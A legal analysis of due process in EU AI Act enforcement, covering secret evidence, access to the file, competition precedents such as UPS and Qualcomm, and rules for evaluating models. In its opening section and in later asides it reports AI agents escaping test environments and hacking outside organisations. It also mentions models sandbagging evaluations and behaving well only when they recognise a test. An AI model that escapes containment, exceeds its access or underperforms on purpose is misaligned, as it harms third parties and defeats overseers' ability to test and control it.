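# Due process when the evidence against an AI company is secret: weights, training data and model evaluations

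## The evidence, the secrets and the rights at stake

Before a public body may punish anyone, due process requires it to tell the accused the case against them, show them the evidence and consider their answer. A court must also be able to review the result. Secret evidence makes these guarantees harder to meet, and much of the evidence in cases about artificial intelligence is secret. Anyone who copies a trained model can use it, so developers have good reason to guard theirs. Investigators also have good reason to guard their test questions, because a developer who knew them could prepare its model for them.

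Competition authorities have faced a version of this problem for decades. When they examine a merger or a cartel, they collect prices, contracts and customer lists from competing firms, and they often let a few outside lawyers and economists see material that the firms themselves may not. The European Union has adopted this method for AI cases. How well it works there will depend largely on what the evidence is and who has a reason to hide it.

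Names for the participants vary between legal systems. The authority is the public body that investigates and decides, such as the AI Office of the European Commission (the EU's executive), the UK Competition and Markets Authority or the US Federal Trade Commission. The accused company is the company to which the authority has addressed its provisional case. A complainant is a person or company that asked the authority to act or claims harm from the conduct. The file is all the documents the authority gathers, including those it never relies on.

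The EU has written the most detailed rules for such cases. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure separately.

### The kinds of evidence

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 illustrate what an investigator might look for. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

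Lawyers are most familiar with documentary evidence, such as risk assessments, emails, test plans and incident reports. A risk assessment written before such an escape could prove that the company knew its test environment had a route to the internet and went ahead anyway.

Usage logs record what people asked a model, what it answered and which commands it ran on other machines. They could prove when an escaped agent reached another firm's server and whether that server was in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic where in the EU the incidents had effects.

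Training data is the text, images and code from which a model learned. It matters most in copyright cases, where a search might find a newspaper archive whose publisher had refused permission for such use. These collections are too large for anyone to read, so the proof is the result of a search, and the other side will want to know how the authority searched. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that copyright came up at the start of EU enforcement, alongside cybersecurity and safety.

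An evaluation tests a model using tasks, instructions, supporting software, repeated runs and a scoring rule. If a model broke into forty of a hundred practice networks, that result could prove that its developer should have treated hacking as a serious risk before release.

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. An authority that could compare two sets of weights could prove that the model on sale differs from the one the company tested for safety.

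The last kind of evidence is measurements of a model's internal activity. A model computes long lists of intermediate numbers as it processes text, and researchers can train small detectors to find patterns in them. These measurements might support the claim that a model behaved well in a test because it had recognised the test. They are probably the most contestable evidence, because competent experts can accept the same numbers and still disagree about how to interpret them.

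Documents, logs and training data exist before an investigation begins, but the authority often produces evaluation results and internal measurements itself, through choices that others might have made differently. The closest parallel in competition practice is an economist's model of a market. A company can answer a cartel email by reading and explaining it, but to answer a test result it needs to know how the authority ran the test, and perhaps to run it again.

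### Who holds the secrets

The most valuable secrets in the file are the accused company's own weights, source code, training methods and unpublished safety tests. Keeping them secret is not unfair to the company, which already knows them, but complainants cannot see them. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her books cannot search the training data, and a business that an AI agent attacked cannot read the developer's logs of the attack.

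When evidence contains other firms' secrets, the accused company itself may not be allowed to see it. An authority may try to show that a developer's safeguards fall short of what the industry can do by relying on what a rival told it in confidence about the rival's safeguards. The Commission may already hold such material, since Constantin reports that its first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One provider's answers could end up in the file against another. A victim's records raise the same problem. Hugging Face's full account of a break-in would presumably expose the weaknesses that let the agent in, so it may not want OpenAI to read the account, but OpenAI could hardly dispute the extent of the damage without it.

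Individuals are a more awkward group. The accused company often already has its users' conversations in its logs, so the concern is keeping them private from everyone else. A whistleblower mainly needs protection from the company. Blacking out a name may not be enough, because a memo that only four employees received still points to its source.

The authority also has secrets to protect. If it shows a company its hidden test tasks, the company can train its next model on them, which would make the test unreliable. Some findings are dangerous to disclose, such as a prompt that reliably disables a model's safeguards. The owner of a business secret can usually consent to its disclosure, but no single owner can consent to disclosing such a finding, because a leak would harm the public. The Commission also keeps its internal documents and those of its advisers out of the file that companies may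 see, although it may still use what it needs to prove an infringement. One of those advisers is a panel of outside experts, each of whom has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

A single evaluation report might contain measurements from inside the accused company's model, the authority's hidden tasks and a rival's score for comparison. The company, the rival and a complainant would each need a different version.

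### The rights

The accused company has a right to know the case against it. In the EU, before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view, and give the provider an opportunity to be heard (European Commission, *Article 101*). The equivalent document in competition law is called a statement of objections.

The company has a right to see the evidence against it, but that right has always been limited. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person access to their own file, subject to the "legitimate interests of confidentiality and of professional and business secrecy". Judges have had to work out how much an authority must disclose for its decision to stand.

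The company has a right to answer. The European Commission's regulation allows at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of supporting evidence, but does not provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks may be enough to comment on a set of emails, but it could be very short for a company that wants to repeat a long series of model tests with outside experts, who must first get access to the details. The company may ask for more time if it gives reasons.

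The company also has a right to a court. The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so its judges may cancel, reduce or raise a fine themselves. They can use that power less effectively if they cannot examine the evidence behind the fine.

Complainants have much weaker rights than the accused company. A downstream provider, meaning a firm that builds on someone else's model, may give its views before the Commission closes a case that began with its complaint. But the regulation gives only the accused company and its advisers access to the file.

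### From information request to court

The EU's main powers in a case against a provider of a general-purpose model are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. The Yicai reporter 高 (2026) describes them as one toolkit in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

1. The authority learns of a possible breach, from the press, a complaint, a whistleblower or the company itself.
2. It asks the company for documents and information. A refusal is itself grounds for a fine, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes.
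3. If paper does not settle the matter, the authority or experts it appoints may evaluate the model, with access that can extend to the weights.
4. It may invite the company to a structured dialogue, and the company may offer binding commitments. In urgent cases the authority may order interim measures.
5. It formally opens proceedings that could end in a fine.
6. It sends its preliminary findings. From then on the accused company may ask for access to the file.
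7. The company answers in writing.
8. The authority imposes a fine or closes the case. It may reopen a closed case, for instance if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.
9. The company may challenge the decision in court.

The Commission formally opens proceedings late in this sequence. It may use its investigative powers beforehand, so an investigation can run for months before proceedings open. At this stage it may also order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, and these can include keeping a model off the market. Access to the file begins only with the preliminary findings. Under the regulation, a company could therefore have its model kept off the market for a time before it had any right to see the evidence behind the order.

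The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even a request for documents, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period does not run while a case is before the Court. Evidence therefore has to last for years, because both sides may need a log that a company deletes after ninety days or a model version that it retires.

### Enforcement in December 2026

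The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

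On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information". Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the title understated them. Providers of models with systemic risk, who have the heaviest duties, received additional questions. Mätzler adds that by then members of the public, insiders and firms that build on other companies' models each had their own way to report a suspected breach to the Office.

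In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Uuk writes that in November the Commission was asking for further information on how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response, and what was behind reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

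On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This is compatible with talk of an "investigation", since requests for information come well before proceedings open. Neither company had received preliminary findings, so neither yet had a right to the file.

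So far the Commission's evidence seems to be largely what the companies have chosen or agreed to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the heaviest obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results for itself.

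Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Any decision on that argument will probably depend largely on records that only the companies have, such as those showing what each test was for and how close the model was to release.

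## How much must be disclosed for a decision to stand

No company has yet been fined under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so no court has ruled on how much of the evidence behind such a fine the company must see. The closest guide is a series of EU judgments on cartels, mergers and abuse of market power. They should apply to AI cases too, because the Court of First Instance, in *Solvay SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), called the rights of the defence a fundamental principle in all proceedings that may end in sanctions. That court, now the General Court, hears challenges to Commission decisions, and the Court of Justice hears appeals from it on points of law.

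The right to see one's file is part of the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter. The European Commission's procedural regulation for AI cases requires the Commission to weigh, for each document, the company's need to see it against the harm disclosure might do to whoever supplied it. The accused company always receives at least a redacted version of every document mentioned in the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and experts normally see the whole file unredacted, and the Commission may withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances. But the Charter ranks above the regulation, so a company that received everything the regulation provides for could still argue in court that it had received too little.

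### Evidence that incriminates and evidence that might help

In *Solvay*, the Commission accused Solvay, a Belgian chemicals group, and its British rival ICI of staying out of each other's home markets for soda ash, a raw material for glass. It fined each company 7 million ecus (the euro's forerunner). The Commission had no direct evidence of a current agreement, so it inferred one from the lack of trade across the Channel, an old market-sharing pact and frequent contacts between the two firms.

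At a hearing that Solvay did not attend, the Commission produced about ten papers from ICI that supported the accusation and that Solvay had never received. The court said this did not in itself invalidate the decision, because even if using the papers was unlawful, judges could ignore them and ask whether the remaining evidence still proved the accusation.

The Commission had also withheld ICI papers it had gathered for a separate case, in which it accused ICI of dominating the British market. Solvay argued that it had its own commercial reasons for not selling in Britain, and evidence of ICI's dominance there might have supported that defence. The court asked only whether disclosing these papers might have influenced the procedure and the content of the decision. It found that disclosure might have done so, and annulled the decision.

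The two tests differ because a court can disregard a document, but it cannot easily work out what argument a company would have made from documents the company never saw. The Court of Justice took the same approach in 1999 in the appeal of Hercules, a member of a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. Hercules had to show only that it could have used the missing documents in its defence, not that the Commission would have decided differently. It still lost, having by then read the other producers' replies to the Commission and found nothing in them that cleared it.

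In *Aalborg Portland A/S v Commission of the European Communities* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that what a company must prove depends on the kind of document it was not shown. The Court also held that the Commission may not decide alone which documents would help the defence, although it may leave out those with no objective connection to the accusation. A company has no right, however, to question the people who wrote the documents that incriminate it. This limit may matter a good deal in AI cases, because a developer could not insist on cross-examining the engineer who tested its model and would depend on what the authority discloses about the test.

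The rule on incriminating documents causes fairly few problems for an authority with plenty of evidence. *Bolloré SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), a Court of First Instance judgment on a carbonless paper cartel, again treats excluding the undisclosed document as the remedy. An authority might rely on an undisclosed email to prove that a developer knew its test environment had a route to the internet. The finding would survive the email's exclusion if the developer's own risk assessment, which the developer has seen, proved the same thing.

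Test results are harder to sort into incriminating and exculpatory evidence. In the earlier example of the model that broke into forty of a hundred practice networks, the forty successes incriminate the developer, but the sixty failures may help it. The records of the successes may also help it if they show that the testers gave the model hints. An authority that disclosed only the total would be withholding both kinds of evidence.

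### UPS v Commission

The closest precedent for evidence of this kind comes from a proposed merger of two parcel companies. In June 2012 the American firm UPS asked the Commission for permission to buy its Dutch rival TNT Express. On 19 October the Commission sent its statement of objections, provisionally finding that the merger would harm competition in 29 countries. It relied on an econometric model, which used economic data to estimate how much prices rise when a market loses a competitor, and then predicted the merger's effect on prices in each country.

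UPS answered in writing on 6 November, and its economists spoke at a hearing on 12 November. They found technical problems in the model and proposed solutions, some of which the Commission adopted. As the predicted price rises shrank, the number of countries in the case fell from 29 to 15. On 21 November the Commission settled on the final version of its model, which it never sent to UPS. It prohibited the merger on 30 January 2013.

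The change was in how the Commission measured market concentration. At the estimation stage it measured it in steps, as UPS's economists had recommended, but at the prediction stage it used a continuous measure, in which even small changes count. The two sides had discussed the stepped measure many times, but the file contained no sign that they had discussed using a different measure at each stage. UPS argued that the combination departed from standard economic practice and that its own experts could not reproduce the results.

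The Commission replied that the final model was only marginally different from the versions UPS had seen, that UPS had sent five studies late in the procedure, and that the prohibition also rested on many other kinds of evidence. The EU General Court rejected these arguments in *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2017). It accepted that the versions had much in common but held that the changes were not negligible. The Commission also had more than two months to send UPS at least the essential elements of the final model.

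UPS had to show only that there was "even a slight chance" that it could have defended itself better, not that the decision would have been different. The court found that test met because UPS had already influenced the model by criticising it, and earlier changes in the model's results had already led the Commission to drop countries from the case. The court annulled the whole decision without looking at UPS's other arguments.

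The slight-chance wording comes from another Solvay judgment, issued in 2011, which ended a related soda-ash case. In that case, the Commission had lost several binders of its file, and nobody could rule out that they had contained something useful to the defence.

The economics consultancy Oxera described the failing in UPS as fairly technical in *Return to sender* (2018), and the Commission understandably thought it excessive to lose a 450-page decision over a variable. On appeal it argued for a stricter test for annulment. The Court of Justice of the European Union refused in its *Judgment in Case C-265/17 P Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), reasoning that a higher threshold would weaken the Commission's incentive to be open about how it builds its models and would make later court review less effective. The Commission had to reconcile the speed that merger control requires with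 the rights of the defence, so it could not change the substance of a model after the statement of objections without telling the companies and letting them comment. The court did not have to decide first whether the model was incriminating or exonerating evidence, so the problem of sorting evidence into those categories does not arise for models.

UPS gained very little from the annulment because FedEx had made an offer for TNT in 2015 and the Commission had approved it in January 2016, more than a year earlier. UPS then claimed €1.742 billion in damages, nearly all of it for the savings it had expected from its own merger with TNT.

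A slight chance of a better defence was enough to overturn the decision, but not to win compensation for it. The EU General Court, in *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2022), agreed that withholding the model was a serious enough breach to make the EU liable in principle. But UPS also had to show that the breach had caused its loss, and it could not. It had announced on 14 January 2013, before the formal prohibition, that it was giving up the bid, and it never bid again. It owed TNT the €200 million fee for the failed merger under a contract it had signed freely. The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023).

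The damages case also shows that a company can lose a complaint about undisclosed evidence by not requesting it specifically and on time. UPS complained that it had never seen 484 internal FedEx documents, but the General Court found that it had not asked for them properly at the time. Its request to the hearing officer, an independent official who settles disputes about access in competition cases, had referred in general terms to any evidence that might help it. When the Commission refused it other FedEx material on 11 January 2013, UPS had a week to go to the hearing officer and did not. The AI regulation creates no hearing officer. Outside advisers who want their client to see more of a document must ask the Commission itself, within one week of getting access.

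### What UPS means for tests of AI models

An evaluation involves many choices like the one that lost the Commission the UPS case. The testers decide how to word the instructions, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, whether a half-finished break-in counts, and what to do with runs in which the model refused. Suppose an authority reports that a model completed 40 percent of its hacking tasks, and the company objects that the testers allowed ten attempts at each. The authority reruns the test with three attempts, changes the scoring software along the way, gets 25 percent, and relies on the new figure. That figure is better for the company, as the final model was for UPS, but under the UPS rule the authority would still have to show the company the new set-up and let it comment.

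The AI regulation does not deal with this situation, so the rule would have to come from the case law. The Commission would probably find the rule harder to avoid in AI cases than in mergers, because it has years in which to impose an AI fine. Even the short statutory deadlines in merger control did not excuse it from complying.

An authority might argue that its test software and scoring notes are internal documents, which stay out of the file. That argument is weak wherever the decision relies on the test result, because the econometric model that the Commission should have disclosed in UPS was also its own work. The argument is stronger for drafts and abandoned tests. But a defence lawyer would want to see an abandoned test in which the AI model behaved well, and no court has yet decided whether such a test counts as an internal document.

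UPS also complained that the Commission had not told it in advance what proof of the merger's benefits to consumers it would accept. The General Court rejected this complaint in 2022 because proving those benefits was UPS's job. By analogy, an authority must disclose how it tested a model, but it probably need not say in advance what evidence it would accept that the developer's safety measures work.

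### Qualcomm and the missing notes

An authority can also breach the rights of the defence by failing to record evidence. In January 2018 the Commission fined the chip designer Qualcomm close to €1 billion for paying Apple to buy mobile chips only from Qualcomm. The General Court annulled the decision in 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of dominance on the LTE chipsets market* (2022), a press release on the ruling, the Commission must record the precise content of every interview it holds to collect information about the subject of an investigation. It had not fully done so for its meetings and calls with third parties.

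The National Law Review counts seven such meetings or calls. The Commission produced brief notes of four of them, only after it had issued the decision, and no notes of the other three. The Commission pointed out that it had used nothing from the meetings against Qualcomm. The court found this irrelevant, which follows from the test for evidence that might help. Without notes, nobody can tell whether anyone interviewed said something in Qualcomm's favour.

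The Commission also made a mistake similar to the one in UPS. Its statement of objections covered two generations of mobile chips, but its decision covered only one. Qualcomm's economists had built their defence on data about both markets, and narrowing the case changed which data mattered, so the Commission should have let Qualcomm adapt that defence. If an AI authority accused a developer of neglecting both cyber and biological risks, then fined it for the cyber risks alone, it might also have to let the developer revise its defence.

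Qualcomm also won on the substance, because the Commission had not taken into account that Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for its iPhones for most of the period. The case therefore does not show that bad notes alone would have been enough to annul the billion-euro fine.

The day after the Qualcomm ruling, the Court of Justice partly annulled a decision on a cartel in optical disk drives, again for a breach of defence rights. *Hear me out* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2022) interprets the two rulings as a sign that EU courts now require more of the Commission than they did ten years earlier. In the disk drive case, however, the fines stayed in place.

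The duty to record interviews comes from the EU's competition regulation. Chillin'Competition (2022), a competition law blog, traces it to an earlier judgment about the chip maker Intel. In 2023, in cases brought by French supermarket groups, the Court of Justice held that the duty also covers interviews before a formal investigation opens. The AI regulation has no rule on taking notes of interviews, but a cautious AI Office would still take notes whenever it talks to whistleblowers, victims or rival developers.

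### The UK: Meta and the redacted fact

In November 2021 the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a searchable library of short animations Meta had bought the year before. Meta challenged the order in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. In *Meta Platforms v Competition and Markets Authority* [2022] CAT 26, the tribunal ruled for the CMA on the competition arguments but for Meta on the redactions.

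The CMA had learned that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had acquired Gfycat, a rival library. The purchase was confidential, so the CMA blacked it out of the documents it gave Meta. But it was relevant because another social media company had bought another supplier of the same product, and Meta could have argued about what that implied for the market. The tribunal found that the failure to tell Meta undermined the whole decision.

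Unlike in the EU cases, Meta received the document, but the redactions hid a single fact in it and left Meta unable to see that there was anything to answer. Redacting the price Snap paid would hardly have mattered. In an AI case, the equivalent of the hidden fact might be that a rival's model had failed the same safety test, which a developer accused of falling below industry practice would want to know.

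The consequences were milder than in UPS. The CMA took the decision back, disclosed what it had hidden, heard Meta again and reached the same result in October 2022. Meta accepted it and sold Giphy in 2023. A breach of this kind can delay an authority by only a few months if it can repeat the procedure quickly.

### The US: weighing the cost of another safeguard

US courts start from a different question. The Constitution forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law, and *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) is the Supreme Court's general method for deciding how much process that requires. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that they should have given him a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

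1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that written medical evidence was fairly reliable, that a later hearing could restore any payments wrongly stopped, and that giving everyone a hearing beforehand would be expensive.

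An AI evaluation would come out differently on the second factor. A doctor's report is a familiar document that another doctor can check, but a success rate from an undisclosed test might be wrong for reasons no outsider can detect. Letting one outside expert inspect the records and repeat some of the runs would reduce that risk considerably, with a modest added burden. If repeating the runs would reveal the hidden tasks, though, the third factor would weigh heavily against it. The balancing test matters most for quick or informal decisions, because in a contested case before the Federal Trade Commission's own judges, the company already gets a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination.

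The American case closest to a secret evaluation is *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated its teachers with software from a company called SAS, which used students' test results to estimate each teacher's contribution. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district could not verify the scores. The teachers' expert got limited access during the lawsuit but still could not reproduce them. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's data could mean recalculating everyone's scores.

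The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were correct. He did not order SAS to hand over its code. He reasoned that SAS was entitled to keep its secrets, and that the remedy was for the district to stop basing employment decisions on an algorithm that the people affected could not check. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on scores they could not verify.

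The Houston ruling came from a trial judge before any trial, so other courts need not follow it. But an AI authority could easily face the same problem as the Houston school district. If the authority hired a private testing firm that refused to reveal its tasks or scoring code, the firm could keep them secret, but the authority might be unable to use the result.

### What a reviewing court can do

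Judges can read documents that one of the parties has not seen, but as a general rule the EU's General Court may base its judgment only on material that both sides have been able to discuss. The main exceptions concern national security, where some legal systems use closed proceedings. In the UPS case, the General Court ordered the Commission to produce documents and let UPS's representatives study a confidential one at the court's registry for four weeks, after they signed confidentiality undertakings. Both sides commented on it, and the court held the whole hearing in private. The court's rules also allow it to order a summary instead.

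A court can also appoint its own expert. The Court of Justice did so in a case about wood pulp producers whose prices had moved together. Its experts concluded that the ordinary working of the market explained the prices more plausibly than collusion did, and in 1993 the court annulled most of the Commission's findings on prices. EU courts have rarely appointed experts since. This may be their most useful power when a model evaluation is disputed, because three judges would struggle to decide which of two contradictory expert reports was right. US federal judges have a similar power under the rules of evidence. The UK's tribunal usually has an economist or another specialist on the panel.

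If the authority never disclosed an incriminating item, the court can disregard it and judge the decision on the remaining evidence. A fine for three failures might then become a fine for two. If the missing material might have helped the company, or if it was the authority's own model, the court usually annuls the decision.

A court cannot repair the breach by disclosing the evidence itself. The Court of First Instance held in *Solvay* that judicial review is no substitute for a full investigation, and the Court of Justice confirmed in *Aalborg Portland* that access during the court case comes too late. UPS, for example, learned of the last changes to the model during the court proceedings, through an order of April 2016, and the court still annulled the decision.

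After an annulment, the authority may usually start again from the point where it went wrong. The CMA did this with Meta in four months. Starting again would be harder in a case involving a model evaluation if the developer had since retired the model, or if the authority had not kept the exact version of its test.

### A checklist for one piece of evidence

An official who is preparing a decision could put these questions to each item in the file.

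1. **Does the decision rely on it?** If so, the company must see it in a form that it can answer. If that is impossible, take it out and check whether the remaining evidence proves the same point.
2. **Could the defence use it?** Let the company's outside advisers judge this, not only the case team. Include failed runs, abandoned tests and interviews that led nowhere.
3. **Did the authority produce it by a method of its own?** Disclose the final version of that method, with enough detail for an expert to check the result.
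4. **Has anything changed since the company last commented?** This includes changes in its favour and a narrower accusation. Send the change and set a deadline for a reply.
5. **Does a redaction hide a fact?** Read the redacted version as the company would. If a reader could not tell that there is a point to answer, add a summary.
6. **Does an outside supplier refuse to let anyone check it?** Then find another way to prove the point.
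7. **Could a judge's expert still examine it in five years?** Keep the records, the software and, where possible, access to the model version.

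## Collecting and recording evidence from a model

An expert who checks a model test years later can work only with what the testers kept. The EU has detailed rules on how the Commission gets access to a model, but almost none on what the Commission must record during that access.

### Documents first, then the model

An investigation normally starts with a request for documents and information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires it to draw up, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A precise request helps the Commission, because it can hardly prove that an answer was incomplete if the question was vague.

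According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the AI Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Documents on these subjects may still leave out the judgements behind them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible. In a single case, the Office could ask a provider why it stopped testing when it did, which would put the answer on record before either side knew how much it mattered.

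The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds. The office may check a provider's compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of the most powerful models, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires a majority of its members to back an alert.

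If the Commission tested one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for compliance, the company could later argue in court that its written replies had been sufficient and that the test should never have happened. That argument would not apply to a test for systemic risk.

### What the access decision must specify

Under Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, a decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and set a time limit. It may also set minimum speeds. An agent in a hacking test may call the model thousands of times, so a slow connection can stop the test about as effectively as a refusal. Providers must also remove any constraint that would "materially impede" the evaluation.

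The regulation lists several kinds of access, which the Commission may combine.

| Access | What the testers can do | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface (API) | Send the model text and read its answers, as a customer's software would | The product on sale gives usable instructions for an attack |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools reserved for staff | What the model can do without the filters that customers meet |
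| Source code | Read the programs that train, run and filter the model | A safety filter did not cover some customers |
| Weights | Examine the model directly and compare copies | The provider released a different model from the one it tested |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the machines that run the model | A test environment had a route to the internet |
| System state | Look at, and change, what the model is working with during a session | The model behaves worse once the testers remove signs that it is in a test |

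Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and the regulation does not limit it to that. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported this breadth on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. He cited the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent evaluator. METR reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test model versions without their safety measures. The final text does not mention such versions, but employee-level access would probably cover any that staff can use.

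Two trade associations argued for less access. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and communications firms, wanted the public interface to be the normal method and deeper access a last resort. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to giving third parties any access to weights. It pointed out that the EU's voluntary code of practice accepts interface access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead, and warned that governments with weaker legal protections might also demand access to weights. It also feared that a power to "modify" the system state would let officials alter a live model.

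The Commission kept both the reference to weights and the word "modify", but added that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A company could therefore argue in court that the access requested is not appropriate. For example, testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests does not obviously require its weights.

BSA raised another difficulty that the final text does not resolve. A model may run on a cloud company's machines and, once its developer has published the weights, on thousands of machines unknown to the developer. The provider cannot give access to computers it does not control, so an Article 92 request may not reach some of the best evidence of how a model behaved.

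A company that thinks a decision goes too far has few ways to resist it. According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch business association AI & Partners complained that the draft had no procedure for contesting the terms of access before complying. The final text has none either. The company can ask the EU General Court to annul the decision, but the deadline still applies unless the judges suspend the decision in the meantime.

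### From the March draft to the July text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and adopted the regulation on 20 July, with changes that follow the complaints fairly closely. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* both described the draft.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | None in the article on access | Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation |
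| Provider's logs of the Commission's access | Commission may order the provider to "disable and remove" them | Commission may order the provider to disable them |
| Expert's earlier contracts with providers | Commission considers the previous 12 months | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months |
| Expert's declaration of interest | Not required | Required |
| Provider's objection to an expert | No procedure | Provider may send reasoned observations |
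| Removal of an expert | No rule | Commission may end the appointment on three grounds |
| Live data through an interface | Commission decides the method | Commission still decides, but may first invite the provider to propose another |

### Choosing and challenging the experts

The Commission may test a model itself or appoint outside experts. It can choose them through a public call, which may produce a standing list, or through a contract procedure under the EU's financial rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

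When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider. None of these automatically disqualifies anyone. Uuk compared the draft with the rules for medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency bars people who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare interests from the past five years. He proposed stricter limits for AI evaluators too, but only from August 2028. Until then he would let evaluators come straight from AI developers, because so few others are qualified. The regulation does not include his proposed one-year ban on evaluators joining a provider after an evaluation.

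Experts from outside the panel make the same declaration of interest as panel members, and it covers close family. The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations, but the 2026 regulation does not require it to publish those of outside experts. A provider that has not seen a declaration will struggle to challenge it.

The provider's right to challenge an expert is weak. Even if its observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria, the Commission may dismiss the expert but does not have to. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, but a court would probably overlook the error.) The regulation also does not require the Commission to name the expert to the provider before the test. A provider that first saw the name in the preliminary findings could argue bias only after the test had produced the evidence.

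CCIA Europe also objected to drawing evaluators from the scientific panel, because the panel's job includes alerting the AI Office to risks. A member could vote for an alert about a model and then test that model for the Commission. The panel's rules include a check on whether the evaluation would compromise the member's panel work, but not on whether the panel work would compromise the evaluation. A cautious Commission would not appoint anyone who had voted for the alert.

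The association also worried that an expert who evaluated several rivals might leak their secrets or give them all the same advice. The regulation allows one expert to evaluate several rivals, and this helps when a case compares two companies' safeguards, because results from the same expert and the same method are easier to compare.

### Who keeps the log

When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can normally record every prompt and answer. During an evaluation, those records would include the Commission's hidden test questions. The Commission may therefore require the provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

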